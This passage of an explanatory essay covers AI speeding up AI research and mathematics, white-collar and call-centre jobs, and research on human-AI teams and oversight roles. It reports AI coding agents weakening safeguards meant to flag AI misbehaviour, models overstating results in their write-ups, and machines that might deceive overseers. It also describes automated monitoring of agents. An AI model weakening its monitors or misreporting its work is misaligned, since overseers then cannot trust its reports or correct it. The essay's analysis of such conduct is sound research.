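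Supervision of AI agents is also becoming automated. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed over a billion decisions by its agents in August, and that an automatic monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only about 50 of them. Nobody could read everything that so many agents produce, so people contribute to oversight mainly by designing the monitors and handling the few cases that reach a person.

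There is still a reason to keep some checks independent of the agents. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. A human reviewer may be slower and less accurate than a machine monitor, but a coding agent can't weaken the reviewer by editing code.

### Whether AI has sped up its own development

Completing more tasks doesn't guarantee faster progress. In autumn 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5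 to 2.8).

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If that guess is right, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI assistance.

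The 80 per cent figure is a judgment, since nobody could observe Anthropic in the same months without Claude. The 1.9 figure is also uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. Outsiders can't properly check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

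Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has automated some components of Google DeepMind's AI research but hasn't significantly accelerated it from end to end. According to Decrypt, the company's internal index of capability had been rising steadily. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that by late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

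The two statements are less at odds than they seem. If good ideas are getting harder to find, progress would have slowed without AI, so an index could hold steady even if AI contributed a lot. To measure that contribution, a lab would need to estimate how fast its staff would have progressed without AI, and neither Google's index nor Anthropic's includes such an estimate.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small controlled pilot, found that people using the newer model Fable 5 made as much progress in about 4.4 hours as people using Opus 4.6 made in eight.

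### Having ideas and judging them

Tests of particular skills help explain why people stay involved. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) tested for Epoch AI whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weak evidence of inventiveness.

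This is strong evidence against full automation by those two models. It's weaker evidence that an average researcher would have done better, because Epoch AI could choose a human method already known to have succeeded. Most researchers who set out to improve training don't find a method that good. A fairer comparison would give several researchers the same problem, time and compute, and count their failures too.

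Choosing between ideas is a separate skill. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random guessing would match at least 55 of the 92 labels about one time in 25, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often, so the result leaves some doubt about whether even the best model had any of the experts' judgment. Sarah Wang (2026) repeated the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and the third scored below it.

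The answer key consists of experts' opinions, though, not the results of carrying out the research. A model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. Finding out who judges better would require funding both proposals in each pair and waiting for the results.

### Compute and researchers as substitutes

If models are better at engineering than at choosing experiments, a company could try to manage with less judgment by running more experiments. Whether that works depends on how easily compute and researchers can replace each other. A common formula for research output $R$ is

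$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho},$$

where $K$ is the compute available for experiments and $L$ is research labour, whether people or AI agents supply it. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily one input makes up for a shortage of the other. Economists who study AI research usually call the inputs substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. (In this formula, more compute always makes an extra researcher more valuable, so by the broader definition used for wages the two are economic complements either way.)

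With one unit of each input, output is 1. If AI agents then increase labour a hundredfold while compute stays fixed, output rises to about 30 when $\sigma$ is 2. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, it rises only to 1.98, and no amount of extra labour could push it past 2 because compute would limit it.

A low $\sigma$ would slow down an intelligence explosion, but it wouldn't protect human researchers' pay. In the example, the hundredfold increase in labour cuts the value of one more unit of labour from 0.5 to about 0.0002 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, but only to 0.275 when $\sigma$ is 2. People who do the same work as the agents are therefore worse off when labour can't make up for scarce compute, unless they supply something the agents lack, such as good judgment about which experiments to run on the available chips.

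*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated $\sigma$ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of compute and staff as relative prices changed between 2014 and 2024. One version of the model gave a $\sigma$ of about 2.6, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes, while the other gave roughly zero, which makes them strict complements.

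The versions differ in what they count as an experiment. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the same history can support both. Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies respond by buying 32 times as much of it per researcher. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 32}{\ln 4} = 2.5.$$

But suppose that the leading models have also become 32 times larger, and that only experiments near their size are informative. Each researcher then runs the same number of useful experiments as before. The price of each one has risen eightfold relative to pay, because it needs 32 times the compute at a quarter of the price per unit. Companies haven't cut back on experiments, so $\sigma$ is zero.

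Which version is better depends on how far small experiments can replace large ones, and the training experiments described earlier suggest that this varies. Researchers can learn something about data filtering from small models, but a small test could easily have missed most of the transformer's advantage. So there may be no single $\sigma$ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu's data also cover only four companies, in a decade when outsiders had to estimate much of the spending. Their method assumes that each company could buy the mix it wanted, which is doubtful when chips are in short supply.

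OpenAI's November survey offers a different kind of evidence. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would hypothetically give up 30 per cent of their team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to keep frontier coding agents. If those losses are equally bad, and output takes the form $K^a L^{1-a}$, then

$$0.7^{a} = 0.6^{1-a},$$

which gives $a \approx 0.59$. Compute would account for 59 per cent of research output and staff for 41 per cent. Either loss would reduce output by about 19 per cent, so having the agents must be worth about a 23 per cent increase. That is a modest gain beside the growth in the agents' use, though The Rundown AI notes that the question covered only three months of access, and people may not know what they would really give up. This formula also sets $\sigma$ to 1 by assumption, so the survey can't settle the dispute.

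It does show how much fixed compute could matter even if $\sigma$ isn't low. With these shares, doubling research labour raises output by only about 33 per cent. The ratio $r$ that determines whether software progress feeds on itself would fall to 41 per cent of its value, so an $r$ of 1.2 would become about 0.5.

Cunningham and colleagues put such bottlenecks into a wider model of AI improving itself. They ask whether algorithmic efficiency $A$ would grow ever faster with the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute held constant. The condition is

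$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A} + \varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Each $\varepsilon$ is the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1 per cent, $\dot A$ is the rate at which improvements arrive, and $C$ is AI capability. The first term is usually below 1 because ideas become harder to find. The second term has two steps: better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster. If the three values were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the total would be 0.8, and the acceleration would die out. If AI became twice as useful in research, 0.6 would become 1.2 and the total would pass 1. A shortage of human judgment, chips or data could lower the total again.

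Their rough calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, gains of 15 per cent compound to a fourfold increase, compared with 2.4-fold for gains of 9 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate rests largely on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and the gain per point seems to have been increasing.

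For now, AI researchers seem to have plenty of uses for compute. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure systems, and the chips allocated to that class of model for one kind of training fell by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips. This evidence covers one company in one week, and the replacement work may have been less valuable, but it is more consistent with Noah Smith's assumption that spare compute will have other uses than with an economy that has run out of them.

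### Who does what in mathematics

Mathematicians can separate finding an answer from checking it more cleanly than AI researchers can. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. People played different roles in three results from autumn 2026.

In December, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects called class groups. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems. Mathematicians posed the question in the 1980s. DeepMind would have to run the same agents on the same problem without Pagano to measure what he added.

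*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in October. People had chosen the problem and had already solved it in a proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, took 24 days to translate the proof into a form a computer could check, and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Many people expect AI to supply the ideas and humans to check them, but in this project the roles were reversed.

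OpenAI's release of 6 October is the best evidence of what happens when checking lags behind. The Rundown AI reports that an internal model produced the results and OpenAI published formal versions of many of the proofs. The next day, the company revised fourteen manuscripts. It also withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. Formal proofs prevent this kind of error, so people will probably do less line-by-line checking as more proofs are formalized.

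People will still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement about every whole number greater than 2, but that check won't reveal that the author meant to include 2. Checking the statement requires expertise but takes much less time than checking a long proof. Another AI system could help, though someone who wants the theorem for a purpose has to state that purpose.

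Even choosing the problems may not be a safe job for people, because their choices can hold machines back. One of OpenAI's October results was a method for multiplying very large whole numbers in slightly fewer than $n \log n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of digits. In a note on the algorithm that month, the mathematician David Harvey wrote that $n \log n$ was widely believed to be the best possible. Someone who assigned problems according to that belief would not have asked the machine to look for a faster method.

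Well-known problems may also run short. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the forum user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months. At that pace the other 68 would last about thirteen months, although they are presumably harder on average. Mathematicians can always pose more questions, but, as with Garicano's model, it is unclear whether anyone will value the answers as much.

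In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, a leading prize in mathematics, argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. If they are right, a proof that nobody understands leaves much of the work undone. But an AI system might also become the best teacher of its own proofs, in which case people would come to understand them without necessarily being paid to do so.

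### White-collar jobs and early careers

AI companies and research mathematics employ few people. National employment data cover far more, but seldom show why someone has or lacks a job. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports on a November study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

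Unlike the fall of 700,000, which is a count, the 1.5 million figure depends on the choice of trend. If there were 40 million white-collar jobs at the start (an invented round number), a trend too steep by half a percentage point a year would produce about 1.4 million missing jobs after seven years.

The timing also counts against the AI explanation, because the decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few companies had changed how they worked. Employers had hired heavily during the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates for a year. Those causes could explain why the decline began, and AI could still explain why hiring hasn't recovered. The totals alone don't show how much of the gap is due to each cause.

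Payroll records can provide better evidence because they allow comparisons within a company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used data from ADP, a large American payroll firm. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to those in the least exposed occupations. Employment of experienced workers in the most exposed occupations showed no such fall. The researchers adjusted for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a company-wide hiring freeze caused by interest rates wouldn't produce this result.

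A shock that hit only junior staff in exposed occupations could still explain the declines. For instance, firms that had hired too many young programmers in 2021 might have cut back on those posts. But the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, which is harder to explain without AI. The researchers suggest that AI replaces knowledge from books more easily than knowledge from experience, and young workers have more book knowledge than experience. Wong's model would predict something similar.

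*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark to official records of their pay and hours. By contrast, it found no significant effect of AI chatbots in any of the occupations and could rule out average effects larger than 1 per cent. The two results don't quite conflict, because the Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs and could easily miss a fall in hiring. Employers would probably cut hiring first, since firing costs more. Both studies predate most of the agents that now do research at OpenAI and Anthropic, so neither is a good guide to the effect of current systems.

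### Call centres and radiology

Chatbots do much the same job as call-centre staff, so call centres are a natural place to look for AI replacing workers. Revelio Labs (2026), in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, found that worldwide call-centre employment had fallen 5.3 per cent from its peak in December 2023. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

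A decline that starts in rich countries could also come from companies moving the work abroad. *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Philippine contact centres and business services added about 60,000 jobs in 2025, according to the country's industry association. Relocation can explain where the jobs disappeared first, but it can't by itself explain a fall in the world total. Ordinary websites and apps also save customers from having to call, and Revelio's totals don't separate jobs lost to them from jobs lost to chatbots.

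Radiologists have done much better. Garicano cited record demand for them in 2025, and Deena Mousa (2025), in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year. Like Garicano, she points to legal liability as a reason. She adds that AI systems do worse in hospitals than in tests, and that interpreting images is only part of the job. It took up only 36 per cent of radiologists' time in one study. They also talk to patients and colleagues, supervise scans and teach.

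The last of these explanations lets us estimate how much demand would have to grow. The Swedish breast-screening trial cut radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. A radiologist who only read scans would need 79 per cent more of them to stay equally busy. If reading takes up 36 per cent of her time and her other work grows in line with the number of scans, a rise of about 19 per cent is enough. Ageing populations and cheaper scans could plausibly produce that increase. Demand is less likely to grow enough to keep call-centre workers equally busy, because they spend most of the day on the task that the chatbot does and few customers will call twice as often because they get faster answers.

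## Proposals for keeping people useful, and how far they have been tested

Nobody designed the conditions that have kept radiologists in work, but there are proposals for keeping people useful. Some would redesign AI systems, and others would retrain people, reorganise work or change who owns the compute. Researchers have measured the effects of several changes to AI systems, but the evidence on changes to the economy comes almost entirely from economic models.

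### Training the machine for the team

Developers usually train a machine to be as accurate as possible. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, proposed training it for the team's result instead. In their model, a person either accepts the machine's answer or does the task again. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs $\beta$, and redoing the task costs $\lambda$ in time and effort. Someone who gets the task right with probability $a$ should accept the machine's answer if its confidence is at least

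$$a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

For a person who never errs, with $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the threshold is 75 per cent. The person will redo every case below it, so the machine's accuracy on those cases doesn't matter. Training can sacrifice some of that accuracy to get more correct answers with confidence above the threshold.

Bansal and colleagues tested this on four real datasets about credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. It usually raised the team's expected score, which they calculated from the probability the model gave to the right answer. But the score based on actual right and wrong decisions fell on all four datasets. With one type of model, the expected score on hospital deaths rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while the actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The users were simulated and perfectly rational, so real teams could do worse.

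The threshold is always below the person's accuracy, $a$. Once the machine's justified confidence in every case is higher than $a$, the person should not redo any of them, and the best machine for the team is the most accurate one. The more harm a mistake does, the more confident the machine must be before this happens. If a mistake loses 49 times what a right answer gains, a perfect person should still redo cases where the machine's confidence is below 99 per cent, but few people are right more than 99 per cent of the time.

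Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) say in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that people stop listening to a machine that contradicts them when they feel sure. They therefore trained two models. One agrees with the person on cases where people tend to be confident, which earns trust, and the other is accurate where people are unsure. The system shows advice from whichever model is more confident. They tested it on pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects, using simulated people based on 4,644 real labels. On their own, the simulated people were right 65.1 per cent of the time.

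| System | Machine alone | Person with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The single model trained for the team achieved team complementarity, but the team was only one point more accurate than the ordinary model alone. The team did better with two models, but the person lowered the system's accuracy by more than seven points. Amin and colleagues also stopped training once the models reached human accuracy, "to preserve room for human contribution", whereas a company that wanted correct labels would have kept training.

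*ComplLLM* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to point out information in a text that the decision-maker hasn't used. This could improve the person's decisions, though the model already has the information it points out.

### Passing on the hard cases

A machine can also answer the cases it is sure of and leave the rest to people, which researchers call learning to defer. If it passes on a share $s$ of the cases, the team's gain in accuracy over the machine alone is

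$$s \times (\text{people's accuracy} - \text{machine's accuracy}),$$

with both accuracies measured on the cases it passes on.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The task was to judge whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI rater judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgements that agreed. The AI rater alone was right on 87.7 per cent of sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, people scored 71.3 per cent and the AI rater 60.5 per cent. Giving those 280 sentences to the human raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. The gain shows that people can complement an AI that is better than them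 at the task overall, but Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates it.

Later tests on more varied tasks found little or no gain. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.3 per cent by passing some of GPT-5-mini's cases to people. Their test was far too small to detect a gain of that size reliably, and their raters weren't experts. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and forms of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the human-AI team averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model.

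People could have corrected the model on 12.7 per cent of Shi's questions, so the difficulty was finding those questions. Given one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence would be higher for the right one only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On Xu's tests of spotting deception, confidence was no better than chance. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI systems that were each right 66 per cent of the time, and found that people were more likely to achieve team complementarity with those that better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

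More compute could therefore both help and harm this arrangement. A model that predicts its own errors more reliably will send people more of the right cases, but a more accurate model will make fewer errors for people to correct. The owner can also run the model for longer on the hard cases, or pass them to a larger model, instead of sending them to a person.

### Offering several answers

A machine can offer a person a short list of answers instead of a single one. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) describes a version in which the person must choose from the list. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, makes the list just long enough to contain the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. A higher probability requires longer lists.

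*On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (Babbar, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) found in experiments with 120 people that teams did better when the machine gave them a list of possible answers than when it gave only its top answer. People also do better when they must choose from the list. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) cites a large study in which experts were free to choose other answers. They‌ more often rejected a list that contained the right answer than found the right answer when the list lacked it.

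Simpler lists, without the statistical guarantee, have worked less well. Shi's raters saw three candidate answers in random order. In a lie-detection test, when the model's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, only 11 per cent of those who picked from the list chose the right answer. In Xu's study, showing people two candidates raised their accuracy on the model's least confident cases from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the model's own 37.7. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had already got right.

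As models improve, the lists get shorter. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time can meet a 95 per cent target with one answer per case, leaving the person nothing to choose. The owner could lengthen the lists by raising the target to 99.9 per cent, but this would be worthwhile only if people could still pick the right answer from them.

### Teaching people

An obvious alternative is to teach people what machines can't do, such as the first-hand skills in Wong's model, but machines may catch up before the training ends. Margondai and colleagues find that where AI has overtaken experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to matching or passing it in one to two years. On a test of graduate-level science published in late 2023, experts scored 65 per cent and the best model scored 39. Within about a year, the best models had passed the experts. A student who chose a degree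 because of that gap would still have been studying when it closed. Training that takes weeks is less risky. Google DeepMind's raters improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent with practice, and the combined system improved too.

People can also learn from AI, as professional Go players did. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the chess program AlphaZero for ideas missing from human games, kept those that another program could learn, and turned them into puzzles. Four grandmasters tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same ideas. Their individual scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44. Each attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles at a stage, so the smallest improvement amounts to one puzzle. The study had no comparison group, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched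 AlphaZero's move.

AI's mathematical proofs may be harder to learn from. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) had models prove results from Euclid's *Elements* and compared which earlier results each proof relied on. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to human proofs. However, *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that newer models can explain their moves in English.

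All of this is augmentation, and it may make team complementarity harder to achieve. In the Bayesian framework described earlier, a person helps a strong machine less when the two share more information. A grandmaster who has learned AlphaZero's ideas plays better, but has fewer ideas that AlphaZero lacks.

### Cyborgs and implants

The 2023 essay *Cyborgism*, by Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous writer janus, proposed that AI safety researchers work more closely with language models trained only to predict text. The model writes several continuations, and the person picks one, edits it and asks for more. The person also supplies the goal and keeps a long piece of work coherent. The essay set out a research agenda and didn't report a controlled comparison. Developers have since trained agents to pursue goals through tasks that take people hours, so the person's contribution is less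 distinctive than it was. The proposal was also meant to avoid handing research to autonomous agents, a safety motive that doesn't depend on the person being better at anything.

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. Trials in people have mostly aimed to restore speech or movement to patients with paralysis, so they provide little evidence about whether a healthy person with an implant could improve on a strong AI system. A faster connection would ease the communication limit that Griffiths describes, but it wouldn't increase the brain's own computing power. At Carlsmith's central estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a brain would supply half of the combined compute if connected to an equally fast computer, but about 0.1 per cent if connected to one a thousand times faster.

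That small share could still matter if the brain held information the computer lacked. To test this, an experimenter would compare a person and computer working together with the same computer working alone, ideally with the person's wages spent on extra compute for the second computer. If the person earns $50 an hour and machine time costs $2 an hour, those wages would buy 25 extra machine-hours for every hour of work. Nobody seems to have run such a test on either kind of cyborg. A good implant might even weaken the person's position. For example, if a surgeon's implant transmitted what her hands felt, it would collect the first-hand data that Wong assumes machines lack.

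People may also lose some skill through close coupling. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. After AI assistance became routine, the doctors found a growth in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Studies of pocket calculators in classrooms, by contrast, found that they improved pupils' skills.

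### Judges, clients and signatories

Margondai and colleagues propose that people move from producing work to specifying it, checking it and overseeing AI systems. They concede that this shift appears in experiments but barely in labour-market data.

Checking is the most studied proposal. In the Google DeepMind project, people judging the AI rater's doubtful cases did best when they saw its search results and quotations but not its verdict. This evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI rater was right, and didn't reduce it where the AI rater was wrong. Adding the AI rater's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. With the evidence alone, the combined system reached 91.3 per cent accuracy. But some of those raters had practised in earlier rounds, which may explain part of the improvement. In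 a later round, whose raters had more practice, the evidence made no significant difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made results worse.

The wrong kind of help can be dangerous in safety work. Without help, Shi's raters correctly judged 89.7 per cent of detailed unsafe plans by AI agents. When they saw a model's candidate answers, this fell to 81.2 per cent, so they missed nearly twice as many unsafe plans.

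A role is useful if the results get worse when the person is removed, and reserved if they don't. The raters of doubtful sentences are useful, since accuracy would drop by more than a point without them. A doctor who signs whatever a more accurate machine recommends has a reserved role, which exists because the law requires a signature. Other roles are reserved because people prefer to deal with a human. The dialogue *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) imagines an AI that does mathematics, chooses the next questions and explains the answers better than anyone. It assumes that agencies, charities and companies would then stop paying people for mathematical research, but one speaker argues that students still wouldn't want to work with an AI as they would with a human tutor.

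A role reserved for people can be worth having, and it can last longer than a useful one because better machines don't directly threaten it. But it can become a formality. A doctor who signs ten reports an hour has six minutes for each. If cheap compute raises the number to 600, she has six seconds, and her signature shows who is legally responsible but is little evidence that anyone checked the report. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for some systems, and Jain and colleagues argue that this oversight is effective only if the person adds something.

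### Limiting compute or sharing it

Governments could also make compute scarcer. Noah Smith argues for limiting data centres' use of energy and land to protect resources that people need, but a cap on compute alone can lower wages. Algorithms can also keep improving under a cap on chips, and a better algorithm for one job can lower that job's pay even if no chips are added.

Sharing the ownership of compute, as Restrepo suggests, protects people's income more directly. In the invented economy of designs and inspections, with 99,000 units of compute, 100 workers earn 1.58 each and the owners of compute receive the other 99 per cent of output. If the workers owned the compute equally, each would receive about 157 more. They would be a hundred times richer, and their income would depend much less on whether they complement machines. But shared ownership wouldn't make them complementary, because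 an hour of their work would add no more to output than before.

### Whether machines can learn these roles too

A developer with enough examples can train a machine to choose which cases to pass on, judge an answer or work out what a client wants. The proposals may even speed this up, because each time a person overrules a machine, the correction becomes training data that helps to train that person's replacement.

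Jain and colleagues reply that human preferences are a special case, because people are by definition more accurate than machines about what people want. This is the best reply available, and it holds however much compute grows. A machine may correctly predict which of two kitchens a family will choose 99 times in 100, but when it is wrong, the family's choice is still the right answer. People's wishes also change, so someone has to keep asking. The argument doesn't extend to how those wishes are met, since a family that wants a kitchen that won't flood may be wrong about what plumbing it needs.

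They also argue that a machine which might deceive its overseers shouldn't be the only judge of other machines. That is a good reason to keep people involved even when they are less accurate on average, provided they can still detect the deception. Shi and colleagues suggest that people may eventually need evidence, tests or smaller questions they can verify, because they won't be able to judge the full answers. Machines would have to produce much of that material, so this would still depend on some way of checking those machines.

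Neither argument guarantees much paid work. A firm might need only a few hundred people to investigate its machines, and the family can choose its kitchen in an afternoon, as a customer rather than a paid worker.
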